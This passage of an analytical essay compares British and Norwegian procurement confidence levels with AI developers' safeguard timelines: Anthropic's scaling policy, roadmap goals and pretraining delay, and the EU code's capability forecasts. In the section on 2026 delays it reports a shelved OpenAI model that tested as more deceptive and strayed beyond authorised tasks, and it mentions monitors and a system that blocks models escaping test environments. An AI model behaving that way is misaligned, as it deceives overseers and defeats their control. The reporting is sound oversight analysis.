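The ceiling was defined less clearly than a percentile. The National Audit Office's *Major Projects Report 2009* (2009) describes it as the outcome if between 50 and 90 per cent of the identified risks materialised, which is not the same as a 50 to 90 per cent chance of success. Suppose a project has ten independent risks, each with a 20 per cent chance of adding £10 million. A £50 million reserve would cover only half of them, but it would have more than a 99 per cent chance of being enough. Read literally, the British ceilings were very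 cautious about the risks a team had listed, but they allowed nothing for risks it had missed or underestimated.

### Results against the target and the ceiling

By March 2009 the ministry expected six of its 15 largest approved projects to exceed their cost targets, and five of those six to also exceed their cost ceilings. Delays were more common than cost overruns. Of 13 projects with a usable in-service date, nine were running late, and seven of those had passed their date ceilings.

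Two of the late projects, the Astute submarine and the Typhoon fighter, predated the reform and had no gap between target and ceiling. Five of the other seven had passed their ceilings, compared with the one or two expected if the P50 and P90 dates had been accurate. Eleven projects in all had separate ceilings for their dates. If those ceilings had been true P90 dates and the projects were independent, the chance of five or more breaches would have been about 0.3 per cent. With P70 dates it would have been about 21 per cent, so the ceilings gave roughly the protection expected from P70, NASA's level, or lower.

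The sample makes the problem look somewhat worse than it was. The ministry reported on the projects with the most money still to spend, so troubled projects tended to stay on the list while successful ones dropped off. But some of the projects still within their ceilings had years left to exceed them.

### The A400M transport aircraft

The A400M is a military transport aircraft that Airbus developed for seven European countries. Britain ordered 25. The 2005 and 2009 reports together give the project's target, its ceiling and two later forecasts.

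| | Cost | In-service date |
|---|---|---|
| Target | £2,628 million | February 2009 |
| Ceiling | £2,744 million | December 2009 |
| Forecast in March 2005 | £2,644 million | March 2011 |
| Forecast in March 2009 | £3,285 million | December 2015 |

The gap between target and ceiling, which the ministry called the risk differential, was £116 million and ten months. By March 2005, almost four years before the aircraft was due, the project had used only £16 million of the money, so it looked sound on cost alone. But its forecast date was already 15 months past the ceiling.

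Four years later the forecast cost was £657 million above the target, more than five times the gap, and the date was 82 months late, about eight times the gap. In March 2008 the forecast cost had been only £4 million above target, so nearly all the growth came in the next twelve months. In an explanation published by the National Audit Office, the ministry blamed the increase mostly on a fall in the pound against the euro. It also cited inflation and capital charges caused by delays at Airbus, and the need for more spare parts and safety work.

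The cost ceiling was only 4.4 per cent above the target, so an ordinary change in the exchange rate could have used up the whole gap. Even if the ceiling had been only a P70, a lognormal model fitted to the two figures would have given about a 0.3 per cent chance of a cost as high as £3,285 million. A range that was too narrow is a much more likely explanation than such bad luck.

A team could also bring its costs back under the ceiling by delivering less. In 2004 the ministry expected an upgrade of the Sting Ray torpedo and the British share of the Joint Strike Fighter to exceed their cost ceilings. A year later both were below their targets, because the ministry had reduced the quantity or deferred some of the capability. Sting Ray's forecast cost fell by £195 million to £599 million, below its target of £727 million, though the torpedo was still 41 months late. Buying fewer torpedoes may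 be a sensible way to stay within a budget, but a reduced AI safeguard would protect against less.

### A ceiling without money behind it

Under the British ceiling, a project could spend more, but the ministry kept planning at the 50 per cent level and did not budget for the difference. When several projects needed the extra money at once, the ministry had to find savings elsewhere, often by slowing other work. In a press release carried by Wired-Gov, the National Audit Office blamed underbudgeting and deliberate delays for a £3.3 billion rise in the cost of the 15 largest projects in 2009–10. The National Audit Office's *Major Projects Report 2010* (2010) found that costs on 13 of the 15 were largely stable, so most of the increase came from the other two.

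That concentration was typical. In the National Audit Office's *Major Projects Report 2013* (2014), the 73 projects covered since 2000 had a combined forecast 9 per cent above their approved cost. The 11 largest accounted for all of the £8.8 billion growth, while the 47 projects worth less than £1 billion each were together £224 million below their approved cost. Schedules overran by more than costs did, with projects approved since 2000 running an average of 23 months late, or 35 per cent longer than planned.

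The National Audit Office was also concerned that the ministry might not be allowing enough for risk in its teams' P50 cost forecasts, so some could be too optimistic. In 2005 it had complained that technical and contracting problems, which teams should have identified as risks before Main Gate, were still causing delays every year.

From 2012 the ministry held contingency money centrally. The National Audit Office's *Major Projects Report 2015 and the Equipment Plan 2015 to 2025* (2015) records a contingency of £4.3 billion in a ten-year plan costing £166 billion. The ministry's own independent cost service thought that project teams had underestimated their costs by about £5 billion, so the contingency might not have covered even the expected shortfall, much less unexpected overruns. The ministry also had £9.5 billion it had not yet committed, which offered some protection, but spending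 it on overruns would have meant giving up other purchases.

Twelve of the 17 procurement projects that the National Audit Office examined in 2015 had produced a range of possible costs, up from nine the year before. But the ministry did not publish a range for the plan as a whole. One programme, to maintain the factory that makes submarine reactor cores, slipped by 52 months in one year because the navy unexpectedly needed another core for HMS *Vanguard*. The office recommended that plans allow for such improbable but costly events.

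### What replaced the Major Projects Reports

The 2015 report was the last of its kind. The auditors and the ministry agreed that the format, more than 30 years old, no longer matched the ministry's records and took too much effort to check. Parliament still received an annual audit of the ten-year Equipment Plan, but it covered the affordability of the whole plan and did not regularly test each project against two approved levels. According to the National Audit Office's *Affordability of the MoD's investment plan*, these annual audits ended in 2023, when the ministry expected its equipment to cost £16.9 billion more than its budget.

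The government published a replacement, the Defence Investment Plan, in June 2026. In November the National Audit Office's *Affordability of the Defence Investment Plan* concluded that preparing the plan had improved cost estimating, but that the ministry still needed better cost data and had not decided how to handle future cost pressures. Aviation Week's *UK Defense Plans Lack Detail After 2030, Auditors Warn* called those pressures a looming "bow wave".

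NISTA, the body that oversees Britain's major projects, now rates each one's chance of success mainly by colour. In March 2026 it rated 29 projects green, 109 amber and 34 red, and exempted 17, according to Highways Magazine. Red means that success appears unachievable. The colours may help ministers decide where to intervene, but they don't correspond to stated probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration as outsiders could with the old reports.

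### Norway's review before the vote

Norway began its scheme in 2000 after a run of expensive overruns. Klakegg (2025), in *State of Norwegian Projects*, traces many of the overruns on road projects to poor planning, local political pressure and decisions based on immature designs. Since then the government has required an outside review before parliament votes on the budget of a large project. The scheme covers roads, railways, buildings, computer systems and defence purchases.

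NTNU's *The quality assurance scheme*, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, sets out the rules. They apply to projects expected to cost more than NOK 1 billion (under £100 million), or NOK 300 million for digital projects. Oil and gas are exempt, as are state-owned companies that are responsible for their own investments. There are two reviews:

1. **QA1** examines the choice of concept, such as whether to build a bridge or a tunnel, before the cabinet decides.
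2. **QA2** examines the detailed plan and its cost before parliament decides.

The responsible ministry and the finance ministry commission each review together, and must choose from a group of approved consortia, currently seven according to NTNU's *Concept Research Programme*. At QA2 the reviewers analyze the uncertainty themselves and recommend a target and a ceiling. The agency that runs the project normally receives the P50 as its target. Parliament approves a budget near the P85, and the ministry controls the difference.

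The finance ministry has also paid for a research programme, Concept, since 2002. Its researchers have followed more than 300 projects and compare their final costs with the approved levels.

### How often Norwegian projects met each level

Klakegg reports that 41 per cent of 94 projects cost less than their P50 target and 74 per cent stayed within their P85 budget. With perfect calibration, the shares would have been about 50 and 85 per cent. The first shortfall could be bad luck, since a result that low has about a 6 per cent chance if the targets were true P50s and the projects were independent. The second is harder to explain by luck, because the chance of so many overruns would be below 1 per cent if the budgets were true P85s. Norway's budgets were therefore a little optimistic and worked more like P75s.

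Norway's results still match its confidence levels much better than Britain's do. The result at the target is the more impressive of Norway's two results, because an agency can have 41 per cent of projects finish below the median only if its estimates are close to right before it adds a reserve.

Klakegg took these results from *Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance* (2022), a study he wrote with Morten Welde. It found that about a quarter of 96 projects had cost overruns. Welde and Klakegg attribute the improvement to better estimating methods combined with outside scrutiny. That is plausible, but Norway's road agency began estimating costs as probabilities in the mid-1990s, before the reviews existed, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the reviewers.

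An earlier NTNU presentation, *The Norwegian governance scheme for major public investment projects*, put the share of projects within budget at 80 per cent. The slight decline may only reflect a larger set of projects. *Cost and schedule performance in large government projects* (2024), which covers 111 projects, again found that about three in four stayed within budget, at an average of 5 per cent below it. But the average project finished ten months late, and only about a third met both their budget and completion date. The study also warns of cost and schedule problems on large projects still under construction, which could make the record worse.

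If a third of the projects met both their cost and time limits and a quarter went over budget, between 33 and 58 per cent must have finished on time. Norway's P50 and P85 apply to cost, so the study doesn't test a stated confidence level for dates. For an AI safeguard, the date matters most, and the best-documented scheme has shown no comparable success with dates.

### Who estimates, who pays and who publishes

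| | Britain under Smart Acquisition | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the estimate | The project team | The agency that will run the project |
| Who checks it | Specialists and an approvals board inside the ministry | An outside consortium, before parliament votes |
| Who holds the gap between target and ceiling | The approvals board controlled permission, but the ministry budgeted only for the target | The agency's ministry, within a budget that parliament has approved |
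| Who publishes results | The national auditor, for named projects, until 2015 | Researchers paid by the finance ministry, mostly for projects as a group |

Norway's advantage is mainly in the second and third rows. Its reviewers do not work for the agency proposing the project, and its ceiling is funded. Britain was better at identifying individual projects in its reports, so readers could see exactly how far the A400M had overshot. An AI developer that made its own estimate, checked it internally and held no reserve would be following the British arrangement, but without Britain's auditor.

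### Roads, weapons and safeguards

Norway's good results may be due as much to the type of project as to the institutions. Engineers have built many roads and can compare a new one with earlier ones. The Norwegian averages combine roads with defence purchases, so they do not show that the method works equally well for weapons.

The projects also differ in size. Norway's threshold is so low that many of its projects would have counted among Britain's smaller ones, which as a group also stayed within their approved costs. Comparing a Norwegian bypass with a British aircraft carrier therefore makes Norway's reviewers look more effective than they may be.

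The Norwegian figures also start late in a project's life, because they compare the final cost with the budget set after QA2. By then the designers have settled much of what they will build. The figures therefore leave out cost growth between QA1 and QA2, which the earlier presentation lists as a remaining problem. An AI developer could produce a similarly good record by stating a probability only once a safeguard was nearly finished, when the number would be of little use for planning.

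The Norwegian reserves were small, which suggests that people understood these projects well. On average the final cost was 4.4 per cent above the target and 4.8 per cent below the budget, so the budget was roughly 10 per cent above the target. In the US task force's satellite example, just going from the P50 to the P80 added a third to the cost. On a lognormal model, the uncertainty about the satellite's cost was nearly four times as wide as the uncertainty about the Norwegian projects.

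If the developer in the worked example added a Norwegian-sized reserve to its 12-month target, it would promise the safeguard in just over 13 months. It would have about a 61 per cent chance of keeping that promise, well short of 85 per cent. If it added the A400M's 4.4 per cent instead, the chance would be about 55 per cent.

Some safeguards resemble road projects more than others do. A secure data centre built with proven technology is much like other large buildings, so a developer could learn from how long those took. Protection against misuse of a model that does not exist yet is more like a new weapon, because its designers cannot fully specify it at the start and the people they are defending against will adapt. Britain's record is more relevant to that kind of safeguard, and a ceiling set early would have to be far above the target to justify 85 or 90 per cent confidence.

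## Anthropic's dated safety goals and the delays of 2026

Outsiders could judge British and Norwegian projects because someone had written down the targets in advance. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a similar but much shorter record. In February 2026 it began publishing safety goals with target dates, and it stated in words how confident it was in several of them. By the end of November it was delaying its next model because it had decided that its security and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) were not yet good enough to train that model.

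### The rule before 2026

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes Anthropic's first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). When a model reached certain capability thresholds, Anthropic had to meet the ASL-3 standard for security, deployment, or both.

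The early policy allowed some time through a safety buffer, expressed as a sixfold increase in scale, but this did not work well. Anthropic's (2026) history of the policy includes a review of the first year, in which the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. Its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought the risk was minimal while capabilities improved smoothly, but added that "quantitative predictions may become necessary".

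That review came out in October 2024, together with a non-binding description of Anthropic's planned ASL-3 safeguards. The company was building four layers of protection for deployment, including classifiers, which are models that screen requests and answers. It also listed seventeen security measures, including fake model weights to bait intruders and sweeps of its offices for surveillance equipment. It gave no completion date for any of them.

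Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model crossed the weapons threshold, but could no longer rule it out. The safeguards were therefore in place when the company first thought it might need them, which was the rule's purpose. The seven months between the published plan and the activation provide a rare real-world figure for T_s, the time it takes to get a safeguard ready. The true figure is longer, because many of the security measures already existed when Anthropic published the plan.

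The achievement is harder to judge because Anthropic had changed the security standard eight days earlier. Until 14 May, the only insiders explicitly excluded from the threats the standard covered were highly sophisticated ones under a state's control. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called this a minor revision. The timing drew criticism because the change made the standard easier to meet shortly before the company declared that it had met it. If Anthropic had stated a probability on 1 May of having "ASL-3 security" ready, that probability would have referred to a different safeguard from the one it activated three weeks later.

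### Why Anthropic gave up the rule

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. AINews summarises the company's reasons. In the old policy, Anthropic had acknowledged that one company might not be able to achieve some future safeguards alone, especially those against attacks by states. It had assumed that governments would recognise the danger as models improved and would help. Anthropic credited the old policy with speeding up the ASL-3 safeguards but said that other parts had been difficult to carry out.

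The thresholds had also become hard to apply. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for AI research, but conceded that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed it was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. A prohibition that depends on crossing a threshold is of limited use when the developer can't tell whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic had already begun to address this by promising a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whatever it concluded about the threshold.

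Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates recommendations for the whole industry from Anthropic's own plans. Those plans rely on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets detailed goals, and Risk Reports, which quantify the risk across its deployed models. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

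Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, called the result "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the roadmap is fully subject to change, although Anthropic says it will strive not to make it less ambitious. That is a fair description, but the old commitment was less binding than it sounded, because the company could revise that too, as it had in May 2025. Dated goals also make readiness easier to check, because a missed date can reveal a problem while there is still time to act, whereas a promise to have a safeguard in place "when a model reaches the threshold" cannot visibly fail until then.

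In April, version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy made it clearer that the company remained free to pause development even where the policy did not require it. By 8 July the policy had reached version 3.4, the fifth version in less than five months.

### What happened to the goals

Anthropic's (2026) roadmap covers security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and public policy. The company hopes that public goals will act as a "forcing function" that makes different departments work together. The published version is redacted, but all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in governing the company, can read the full text. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) archives the original wording and dates, so readers can compare an outcome with the first promise as well as the latest one. American law now treats cost growth in weapons programmes the same way.

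By 19 October 2026 Anthropic had closed seven goals.

| Goal | First target date | Stated confidence | Changes | Outcome according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | "Highly confident" | None | Two projects under way by 2 April |
| Internal report on customer data retention | 1 April 2026 | "Highly confident" | None | Complete on 29 March; no follow-up goal |
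| First phase of a prototype for working under extreme security | 15 May 2026 | None | New date of 30 September | "Broadly achieved", but without matching physical controls |
| Prototype for proving which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | None | None | Broadly achieved in full |
| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | None | None | Complete by 8 July |
| Alignment checks based on Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | "High" for some parts, "moderate" for others | Clearer wording in July | Retired on 19 October |
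| Internal red-teaming that matches a public bug bounty | 1 January 2027 | "Moderate" | None | Complete on 6 October 2026 |

Five more goals were open on that date.

| Open goal | Target date |
|---|---|
| Policy proposal on independent evaluators who work inside AI companies | 15 December 2026 |
| Fully automated investigation of attacks that misuse Claude | 1 January 2027 |
| "Eyes on everything": central records of all critical AI development, with AI searching them for threats | 1 January 2027 |
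| Policy options for controlling the pace of AI development, or an explanation for not proposing any | 15 January 2027 |
| "Leveling up across the board": a strong majority of a list of key security improvements | 1 July 2027 |

Anthropic graded all of these goals itself. This hardly matters for some goals, such as writing a report, because it is clear whether they have been met. It matters more for the extreme-security prototype, which was meant to show how the company's main work would look on isolated networks with similarly strong physical security. In April, Anthropic promised to finish the first phase, an inventory of the necessary components and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines, by 15 May. Ten days before the deadline, it postponed the work to 30 September because it wanted the same people to work on the main security goal.

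That may well have been the right choice. In NASA's terms, though, Anthropic replaced its baseline. The first phase took almost six months instead of the planned six weeks or so, but finished on time by the new date. In October the company reported that it had built prototype environments and an inventory of controls but had not focused on physical security, "in favor of other work". A lenient grader could accept this because the first phase required only an inventory and an analysis, but a stricter one could object that a study of extreme security without physical controls leaves out a large part of the problem.

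The same project shows how quickly an estimate of T_s can change. In May, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, the period "when powerful AI may be developed". By October it planned to run trained models in isolated environments in the near future. The two statements may not cover the same work, and isolating a finished model is easier than isolating the research that produces one, as RAND's data-centre design also assumes. Even so, the company seems to have learned more from a few months of building prototypes than from its initial discussions.

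Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" in meeting its red-teaming goal, because it regarded the task as a research problem, but it finished almost three months early. Red-teaming means attacking one's own safeguards to find their weaknesses, and a bug bounty pays outsiders to do the same. Anthropic's internal system equalled or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons. These covered filters against biological weapons, although the goal had also mentioned chemical weapons. The goal was about how well Anthropic finds weaknesses, so meeting it does not establish that the filters are strong enough.

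Anthropic had "high confidence" in the parts of its alignment goal that did not depend on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and "moderate confidence" in the parts that did. Interpretability evidence appeared in all the recent system cards, the documents that accompany new models. However, the company tested its alignment arguments against deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it had intended, and that shortfall seems to belong to the "high confidence" part. It also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data because the checks had found nothing that existing reviews missed. Anthropic retired the goal eighteen days after its target date, while it considered which alignment goals would be most effective, and this left the roadmap with no dated goal for alignment.

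There are too few results to measure calibration. Anthropic met both goals about which it was "highly confident", to within a day. If that phrase meant 95 per cent, the chance of meeting both was about 90 per cent. If the company's true success rate for such goals were only 70 per cent, it would still have had a 49 per cent chance of meeting both. These two goals were also among the easiest on the list, since they required only a report and the start of some projects.

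Stating confidence in words makes scoring even harder. One reader might take "moderate confidence" to mean 50 per cent and another 80, and the success in red-teaming is consistent with either. Anthropic stated no confidence level for three of the seven closed goals, including the only one whose date it moved.

### A security goal dated after the capability forecast

In the roadmap, Anthropic also considered it "plausible, as soon as early 2027" that its systems could fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields that include weapons development and AI itself. It expected to have accomplished most of its goals by then, and its list of the main ones includes the security prototypes, red-teaming, automated investigations, "eyes on everything", the policy proposals and the alignment checks. The list leaves out "Leveling up across the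 board", the broad effort to protect model weights and training from attack, which has a target date of 1 July 2027.

Anthropic had published, in one document, an early date for a dangerous capability and a later date for its largest security project. The two dates are compatible, because "plausible, as soon as" describes an early possibility rather than the most likely date, and many of the listed improvements should be in place well before July. But readers cannot tell from the wording how much risk the company was accepting.

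That risk could have been small or large, depending on what "plausible" meant. When Anthropic launched the roadmap in February 2026, the forecast date of early 2027 was about twelve months away and the security date about sixteen. Suppose the security date is a median and both times have the same proportional uncertainty as in the worked example. If "plausible" meant a 10 per cent chance by early 2027, the median for the capability would be about two years away, and by the formula for the readiness probability, the security work would have a 74 per cent chance of finishing first. If it meant a 50 per cent chance, the security work would have a 32 per cent chance of finishing first.

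### A threshold in the prospectus

Anthropic next addressed timing in the prospectus for its planned sale of shares to the public. In the original version of 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration of its research until afterwards. A week later it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI research. On 10 November it declared that it had met the threshold, judging by its general pace and the models it expected to build rather than what its current models had shown. Zinner, who compared the three versions, found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

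Under the policy, a developer can reach this threshold either by having a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, which the company said was not close, or by doubling the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two would have at the baseline rate. It must be plausible that automation, and not just more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The policy allows Anthropic to "observe or expect" this, so the company could declare the threshold met before any model had demonstrably met it. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day before the filing, Anthropic said it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

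Allowing for expectations is sensible because evidence of faster progress appears only after the research has taken place, so a company that waited for it would always act late. But the rule makes the date of crossing depend on judgement. In August Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures and thought that the company might already have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Reasonable people could therefore place T_c almost four months apart, even after seeing the data.

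METR spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to help from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. The redacted material included forecasts of how future models would score. Anthropic therefore already has some of the quantitative forecasts that a readiness probability would need, though it does not publish them.

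The declaration was also a first test of the roadmap's expectations. The threshold and the roadmap's forecast are worded differently, but both concern AI that greatly speeds up research, and the declaration came before early 2027. Of the six goals that Anthropic had expected mostly to finish by that point, it considered three complete and had retired one. The other two, automated investigations and "eyes on everything", had seven weeks left. "Eyes on everything" is the safeguard against a risk that Anthropic had warned investors about. As AI did more of its research, the company might lose visibility over processes that people would then find hard to understand and control.

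Under version 2.2, Anthropic had attached required safeguards to its AI research thresholds. In November 2026, it said it was "evaluating the implications" of having met this threshold.

### The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had begun holding back parts of their work by September, with temporary pauses and new monitoring. New tools at OpenAI would alert safety and security staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity by a model and pause the model automatically if nobody resolved the alert in that time. Anthropic had built a system to block models' attempts to escape their test environment. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April, which fits its May decision to put the main security goal first.

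Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

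Anthropic's delay came at an earlier stage. The company voluntarily postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay that also proposed legislation. He explained, in a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), that Anthropic had recently decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". The main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

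Anthropic had also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the delay allowed the company to move more people to security and monitoring, and that staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Without knowing how serious those issues were, we can't tell how much safer the model weights have become. But given how many there were, a lot of ordinary work seems to have been left undone before the delay.

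Amodei also announced that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research that improves later models. He described this as an experiment and said that the period might grow. He recommended that legislation require a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend substantially. The difference is understandable, because a company that waits alone falls behind its rivals, while a law would hold all of them back. It also indicates that voluntary restraint can deliver between a quarter and a sixth of the wait that Amodei thinks the law should require.

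### How much time the delays bought

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put Anthropic's measures into its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026) gives the median results in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
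| 60- to 90-day wait, applied to every improvement | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

By contrast, the same model estimated that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low, and all these figures are uncertain, but the difference between them is large enough to take seriously.

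The delay gives engineers much more than two or three extra days to secure the weights. Nobody can steal a model before it exists, so starting pretraining six weeks later gives them six more weeks. In the version of the worked example where the capability is expected after nine months and the safeguard after twelve, six extra weeks would raise the readiness probability from 32 to about 41 per cent, so the safeguard would still probably be late.

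Anthropic's dates lead to a similar conclusion. If pretraining starts in January, it will start five or six months before the target date for "Leveling up across the board", though the company may finish the most important improvements before pretraining ends. Johnson reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) that Amodei could extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January. But Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, waiting until July would put Anthropic at a severe competitive disadvantage.

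### Whether the delays make forecasts unnecessary

One can read the events of that autumn as evidence that developers don't need readiness probabilities. OpenAI tested a model, judged it inadequate and did not release it. Anthropic compared its security with the standard it wanted for the next model and postponed training. Neither decision depended on a forecast of when a capability would arrive, so a bad forecast could not have led either one astray. In October, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, but it slowed down within weeks.

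The immediate cost also looked bearable. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. That is only one morning's price for a company that had been listed for less than two weeks, but investors did not treat a six-week delay as a disaster.

The argument is strongest for OpenAI, because the problem was how a particular model behaved, and the company could discover that only by testing it. OpenAI could not have predicted the result in a project plan a year earlier, although it might have estimated from past experience how often finished models fail and how long repairs take.

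For Anthropic, the evidence points more towards a failure to plan. Security for model weights consists largely of known engineering work, much of which the company had described in October 2024. In February 2026 it gave its main security goal a target date later than the earliest date at which it thought AI might transform research. In May it took people off another security project to work on the main goal. In November, shortly before training of its next model was due to begin, it found that its security was not good enough for that model. Calculating a readiness probability in February would have drawn attention to the gap nine months earlier, when moving engineers to security would have gained more time than a delay in November could.

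There are two reasons to be cautious about that conclusion. First, Amodei did not say that "Leveling up across the board" was the standard Anthropic needed to meet before pretraining, and the company may have had a separate internal plan that it met only partly. Second, Anthropic may have raised its standard at the last moment because of something it had learned. Its research had sped up faster than it recognised at the time, which is a good reason to want better security than it had wanted in February.

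The delay may also have been less of a sacrifice than it appeared. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the six weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause announced so publicly. To settle the question, outsiders would need to know when Anthropic had originally planned to start and what its computers did during the delay.

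Early critics of the essay wanted more than better planning. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and therefore an agreement with China. Mowshowitz wrote on 2 December that Amodei has to believe good operations and moderate caution will be enough, and he considers Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate" (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). If they are right, the safeguards that matter most will not exist for years, and an honest estimate of the probability that they will be ready in time is close to zero. Anthropic would then have to publish a figure that justified a far longer delay than six weeks.

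Amodei has proposed a law that would restore much of what Anthropic gave up in February. He wants governments to be able to stop a company from training or deploying a model that crosses a given threshold if the company's safety and security have not kept pace, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This is close to the rule in version 2.2 but would bind every developer, which fits Anthropic's explanation that it could not keep the rule alone. Like the old rule, the law would still allow a company to comply fully and then discover, weeks before training, that its security was months from ready.

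## The European code's capability forecasts, and how such forecasts have fared

A company that signs the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must forecast when its models will reach the next level of danger, but it does not have to forecast when the safeguards for that level will be ready. Estimating the probability that safeguards will be ready in time requires both forecasts. Capability forecasts have a poor record. Some have been wrong by several years, mostly because the capability arrived earlier than predicted.

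### A forecast for each risk

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to the most advanced models. A developer following the chapter should divide each major risk into "systemic risk tiers", which work much like capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must lie beyond the current model's abilities. The developer then estimates when it will have a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached.

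These estimates "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions". The developer must justify them and explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It may draw on surveys or on forecasts produced with other companies.

The forecast is about when the developer will have the model, which may be months before the developer releases it. This makes the forecast useful for risks such as theft and internal use, which begin before release. It covers only the developer's own models, so it is clear whose progress it describes.

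The option of giving a time range is less helpful, because the developer doesn't have to say how likely the range is to be right. Suppose a developer expects to reach a tier in one to three years. In the formula for the readiness probability, σ_c is about 0.81 if that is a 50 per cent range, but about 0.28 if it is a 95 per cent range.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the code, avoids this problem. It has blanks for the probability of passing the current tier within a given number of months, and for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the arrival date. A developer that filled in 9, 18 and 36 months for those percentiles would have supplied the capability forecast in the earlier worked example.

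### Who has signed and who can check

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the forecasts. Kroet (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign, claiming that the code restricts innovation. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

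A company that doesn't sign the code must still comply with the EU's AI Act, but it can try to do so without a dated forecast. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, for example, describes how the company anticipates a model's risks by comparing it with a "reference class" of similar models. This could help a team prepare for a particular model, but it doesn't predict when models will reach a threshold.

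The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff a few days before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

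Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the most advanced models. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents and how they had changed their practices in response. Uuk (2026) also summarises, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, an open letter to EU leaders, which points out that the most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves.

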